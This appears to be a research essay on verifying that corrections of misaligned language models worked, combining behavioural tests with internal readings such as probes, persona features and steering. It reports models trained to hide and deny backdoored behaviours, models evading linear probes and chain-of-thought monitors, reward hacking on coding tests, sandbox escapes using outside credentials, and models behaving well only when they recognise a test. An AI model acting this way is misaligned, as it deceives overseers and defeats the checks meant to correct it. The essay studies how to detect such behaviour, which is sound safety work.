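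Models trained with inoculation kept less misaligned behavior when they learned from their own answers. In a test with deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under the exact inoculation prompt 11.6% of the time after training on its own answers and 21.6% of the time after training on another model's. This matters because Anthropic uses inoculation in training Claude, which probably learns from its own outputs there.

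Dubiński and colleagues also cite a more realistic correction, in which Monte MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic gave safety training based on human preferences to models that had become misaligned by learning to reward hack. The training used chat-like prompts. Afterward, the misbehavior disappeared in tests that resembled ordinary chats, but up to 70% of it remained in tests where the model carried out tasks with tools.

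### What an internal reading could add

A count of zero leaves more room for doubt than it may seem to. Suppose a tester collects 800 independent answers and finds none misaligned. The highest rate $p$ that would still produce this result 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^{800} = 0.05, \qquad p \approx 0.37\%.$$

To have a 95% chance of seeing even one misaligned answer at a true rate of 0.1%, the tester would need about 3,000 answers.

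An activation gives a number for every answer, including the good ones. As an invented example, suppose that the component along a persona vector averages 0.20 in the original model and 0.26 in the corrected one, with a standard deviation of 0.10 in each. With 800 answers per model, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10^2}{800} + \frac{0.10^2}{800}} = 0.005,$$

so the gap of 0.06 is 12 standard errors wide. Repeated answers to the same few questions aren't fully independent, which makes the real uncertainty larger, but a shift of this size would still be easy to detect. The toxic persona feature in GPT-4o did rise in this way in models that scored 0% on misalignment.

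A graded reading could also let testers search for cues with fewer answers. If a cue produces misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time, a tester needs about 730 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing a misaligned one, and has to repeat this for every candidate cue. If the same cue reliably shifts a persona feature, a few answers per candidate might be enough to pick out promising cues for longer tests.

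This works only if the feature responds to the cue. A trace visible without the cue would be more useful, because the tester would have a warning before guessing the cue. But a conditional disposition might leave the relevant features at their normal level until the cue appears. *Conditional misalignment* measured only behavior, so it doesn't show whether there is such a trace. Running the corrected GPT-4o on the plain questions and reading its persona features would test this directly.

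Comparing a model with its earlier version may also help identify the cue. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which a language model compared another model's activations before and after fine-tuning and inferred the subject of the training data much more accurately than it could by prompting alone. If such a comparison pointed to Python code, a tester would know to put the questions in a coding template.

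### Do internal tools help auditors?

Sheshadri and colleagues tested how well different tools help an auditor find a hidden behavior. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviors, such as flattering the user, favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or inventing citations about AI safety. Half the models learned their behavior from example conversations and half from documents that described it. The researchers then trained all 56 not to admit to the behavior when asked.

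The auditor, another language model called Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most conditions it also had one other tool. At the end of each run, it made ten guesses about the hidden behavior and succeeded if any was right. The researchers ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Uses the model's internals | Success rate |
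|---|---|---|
| Plain text for the model to continue, with many openings written by a helper model | No | 58.0% |
| The model writes the *user's* next message, with many contexts from the helper | No | 53.2% |
| The model continues the opening of a reply, with many openings from the helper | No | 51.6% |
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from a separate automated audit | No | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

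Internal tools helped auditors with some models but not others. The researchers tested two kinds of steering, sparse autoencoders, the logit lens, and activation oracles, which describe a model's activations in words. Among models given the weaker training against confessing, the tools raised auditors' average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% when the model had learned its behavior from documents, but made almost no difference when it had learned from conversations. When the training against confessing was stronger, auditors with internal tools did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse on average than auditors who could only chat with the model.

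An internal signal can suggest what to test. A chat-only auditor identified a model's hidden bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts. With a sparse autoencoder, the auditor saw features for AI governance and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and identified the bias in 8 of 16 attempts. But with two of the prompting tools, the auditor identified it in 15 of 16 attempts each.

In other cases, the auditor had the evidence but didn't use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Honesty steering often made models confess to misbehavior they didn't have, which led the auditor to waste effort on false leads. These false confessions show why a steering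 test needs a control model that never misbehaved.

Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that more capable auditors may make better use of the tools. Their auditor, Haiku 4.5, was a small model even at the time, and much stronger models are now available, so auditors using internal evidence would probably succeed more often today. But better auditors would also write better prompts, so the ranking of the tools might not change.

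The benchmark's task also differs from checking a correction. Its models still misbehave, and their later training only taught them not to admit it. An auditor has to work out what the behavior is, whereas a developer who has corrected a model already knows this and needs to find out whether the behavior can return and under what conditions. A benchmark for that task could include models that had lost a behavior, models in which it was only suppressed, and models that never had it. Auditors would have to tell them apart before anyone retrained them.

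### A strong safety marker in models that comply

Internal signals can also look healthy in a model that behaves badly. Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, measured how clearly 14 open models separate harmful requests from harmless ones. He used 16 matched pairs, such as how to build an explosive device and how to build a birdhouse, and computed

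$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{s}.$$

The two averages are components along the difference-in-means direction, and $s$ is the typical spread within each group. A model passes if $d$ is above 3.5. Messenger then gave each model 20 harmful requests. The table shows six of the 14 models.

| Model | What happened to its safety training | Marker $d$ | Harmful requests complied with |
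|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, chat version | Intact | 4.66 | 5% |
| Gemma 2 9B, edited | Someone suppressed refusal by editing the weights | 4.54 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat version | Intact | 5.67 | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, edited | Someone removed the refusal direction from the weights | 3.33 | 93% |
| DarkIdol, based on Llama 3.1 8B | Someone fine-tuned the chat version to stop refusing | 5.45 | 97% |
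| Dolphin 2.9.4, based on Llama 3.1 8B | Its developers left refusals out of the training data | 1.38 | 82% |

The edited Gemma model and DarkIdol passed the test but complied with nearly every request. All six models that failed complied with at least 75% of the requests, while compliance among the eight that passed ranged from 5% to 100%. In this sample, a weak marker was good evidence that a model lacked safety behavior, but a strong marker did little to show that a model had it. Messenger set the pass mark using the same 14 models, so it may work less well on other models.

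This is probably because the marker measures whether a model distinguishes harmful from harmless requests, not whether it refuses the harmful ones. Zhao and colleagues saw the same combination in a model they retrained to comply with harmful requests, whose representation of harm hardly changed. DarkIdol may be an example from outside the laboratory, although its creator hasn't documented its training.

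Messenger's second test compares the direction itself with the original model's and requires a cosine similarity above 0.8. He counts the edited Gemma model as caught because the similarity fell as low as 0.70 in the middle layers. But the similarity averaged 0.84 across layers, so the result depends on which layers one checks. DarkIdol passes both tests.

The individual numbers are uncertain. Resampling the 16 pairs gave DarkIdol a 95% interval of 2.36 to 6.08, which includes the pass mark, although its marker stayed above 4 at every layer Messenger checked. He counted refusals by searching the first 250 characters of each reply for stock phrases, which may overstate compliance and might partly explain why the unmodified Llama appears to comply with more than half of the requests.

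### When training targets the signal

A developer might want to use a probe during a correction as well as afterward. But if the model can lower the probe's score without changing its behavior, the probe stops being a useful check. Dingeto's model, which was trained to hide its answers from a readout, is an example.

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, cite other studies of the problem, including one by Rohan Gupta and Erik Jenner in which models learned to evade simple linear probes during reinforcement learning, while more complex probes were harder to evade. Wehner and Fritz's own results are more encouraging. They trained the 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 to give less toxic replies to toxic comments, using probe scores in two ways.

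In the first experiment, the model generated five replies to each comment. The researchers used the probe to pick the least and most toxic replies, then used DPO to train the model to prefer the least toxic one. For comparison, they repeated this with a text-only classifier in place of the probe. Afterward, they measured how well they could still detect toxicity, both with probes trained earlier but not used in the correction and with new probes trained on the corrected model.

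| What chose the replies | Toxic replies | AUC of earlier probes | AUC of new probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 23% | – | – |
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Probes worked better on the models corrected with probe scores than on the one corrected with the text classifier. Wehner and Fritz suggest that choosing replies by their probe scores favors keeping the relevant representations intact.

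The second experiment put the probe directly into the training loss, while the model was learning to imitate toxic comments:

$$L = L_{\text{text}} + \lambda\, p_{\text{probe}}(h).$$

Here $h$ is the model's average activation and $p_{\text{probe}}$ is the probability of toxicity that the probe assigns to it. Training can now lower the loss by moving $h$ to where the probe gives a low score, whatever the model writes. In the first experiment, the probe only selected text, so training could not lower the loss directly in this way. With the direct penalty, the AUC of the probes used in training fell from 0.974 to between 0.942 and 0.958, while new probes worked about as well as before. The penalty also reduced the share of toxic replies only slightly, from 38% to 35%.

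These results come from one small model and one training run per method, and the toxicity rates are based on 100 prompts each, but they suggest a precaution for every correction. Probes worked worst on the model corrected with the text classifier, even though that correction never used a probe. A probe trained before a correction may therefore give a clean result because the representation has moved, so developers should train a new probe before trusting that result. They should also keep at least one signal out of the correction.

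### Does good behavior depend on recognizing a test?

The most important cue may be whether a situation looks like a test. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test is conditionally misaligned, and ordinary use is the cue for its bad behavior. More realistic tests can reduce this problem, but testers can't be sure the tests are realistic enough. They can also suppress the model's internal representation of being tested and see whether its behavior gets worse.

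Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025), the capabilities and safety report published with the model, combines internal signals with behavioral tests. Anthropic examined how the model's internal representations changed during training, then inhibited those related to evaluation awareness. It measured the effect on the model's behavior in long simulated audits and in honeypots, which are scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave.

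Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the model recognized many of Anthropic's alignment tests and generally behaved "unusually well" once it had done so. Suppressing the test-related representations made it misbehave more in some cases, but it still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. Recognizing tests therefore seems to account for only some of its good behavior.

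Any steering result, including an increase in misbehavior, has more than one explanation. The model's representation of a test might overlap with a more general representation of suspicious situations, and a less suspicious model may fall for a trap it would avoid in ordinary use. Inhibiting other directions of similar strength would show whether the effect is specific to test awareness.

By 2026, system cards were reporting more test awareness, some of it visible only in the models' internal activations. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026) found that the model's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this had "only modest behavioral effects" so far. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) notes that the model doesn't always mention its awareness of being tested or graded. According to a summary of the cards by the firm Digital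 Applied (2026), hidden awareness of grading appeared in about 24% of training episodes in coding environments with a high risk of cheating the grader. This awareness affected how the model presented its work but not the code itself.

OpenAI's November 2026 card, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. The newer model was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, which makes written reasoning a less dependable substitute for internal readings.

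For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic used an investigator with interpretability tools to review transcripts of automated audits. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness, with scores of 6 or more meaning that the awareness was connected to a concrete choice the model made. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that 43% of transcripts scored at least 6, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that the system card gives little information about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

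Another result from the same release shows why the size of the effect matters. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an environment meant to isolate the model), most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. Test awareness also rose, so the model might be behaving better only because it recognizes the test.

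A comparison with Opus 5.5 makes this explanation less likely. Opus 5.5 had nearly the same test-awareness figure as Mythos 5.1 (36% against 35%) but broke the sandbox's rules in only 3.3% of the scenarios. Models can therefore behave very differently even when their overall test awareness is similar. But the awareness figures come from audits, and the two models could differ more in the sandbox scenarios. Suppressing test awareness in the sandbox would be a better check. If many escapes returned in Mythos 5.2 but not in Opus 5.5, that would suggest that the improvement depended on recognizing the test.

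According to Help Net Security, Anthropic thinks that the models' suspicion of being tested makes their real-world behavior harder to predict. The company combines interpretability research, monitoring during training, tests by outside organizations and other evidence.

### Combining the two kinds of evidence

Behavioral tests and internal signals can each show signs of the corrected behavior or show none, and each of the four combinations calls for a different next test. The table gives a real case of each combination.

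| Behavior | Internal signal | Real case | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | GPT-4o re-aligned with secure code, with 0.1% misaligned answers and little remaining activation of the toxic persona feature | Add cues from the bad training data, such as a coding template, and read the feature again with the cues present |
| Clean | Unclean | The DangerLens model trained on harmful answers and then on safe ones, which refuses nearly everything but has more harmful words in its activations than its twin | Retrain it alongside a matched model, testing after every few examples |
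| Unclean | Clean | DarkIdol, which complies with 97% of harmful requests but has a strong safety marker | Look for a signal closer to the decision to refuse, such as activations just before the reply begins |
| Unclean | Unclean | Claude Mythos 5, which sometimes takes reckless actions while its internal representations mark them as transgressive | Strengthen and weaken the internal signal to see whether it drives the behavior, restrains it or only accompanies it |

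In the last case, the right intervention depends on how weakening the signal changes the model's behavior. Anthropic's analysis shows that the model represents the actions as transgressive while it takes them, but this signal could reflect the same ability to recognize harm that developers want a model to have. If weakening the signal made the model more reckless, training that erased it would be a mistake.

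A model's row in the table also depends on the prompts. The GPT-4o model that Dubiński and colleagues corrected belongs in one of the first two rows when asked ordinary questions and in one of the last two when given the coding prompt, though its weights don't change. A tester should therefore fill in the table separately for ordinary prompts, prompts that resemble the bad training data, and prompts that resemble real use.

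An internal signal should count as "clean" if the corrected model's reading matches those of the original model and a copy given the same amount of harmless training. The developer can also compare these three models when adding cues or retraining.

Reading features and trying cues takes only extra runs of the model, so a developer can do both after every correction. Retraining requires several training runs and many rounds of testing, but it is the only test here that measures removal. If a developer can retrain only a few models, the obvious ones to start with are those that pass the behavioral tests but still show signs of the corrected behavior in their activations.

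Researchers could test whether collecting internal readings is a good use of the budget. They would correct a few dozen copies of a misaligned model in different ways, record each copy's internal readings and its misbehavior with and without the cue, and then count how many bad examples it takes to make each copy relapse. If the readings and behavioral results together predict relapse better than the behavioral results alone, the readings are worth collecting even when every prompt gets a good answer. If they don't, the money would be better spent on more prompts.
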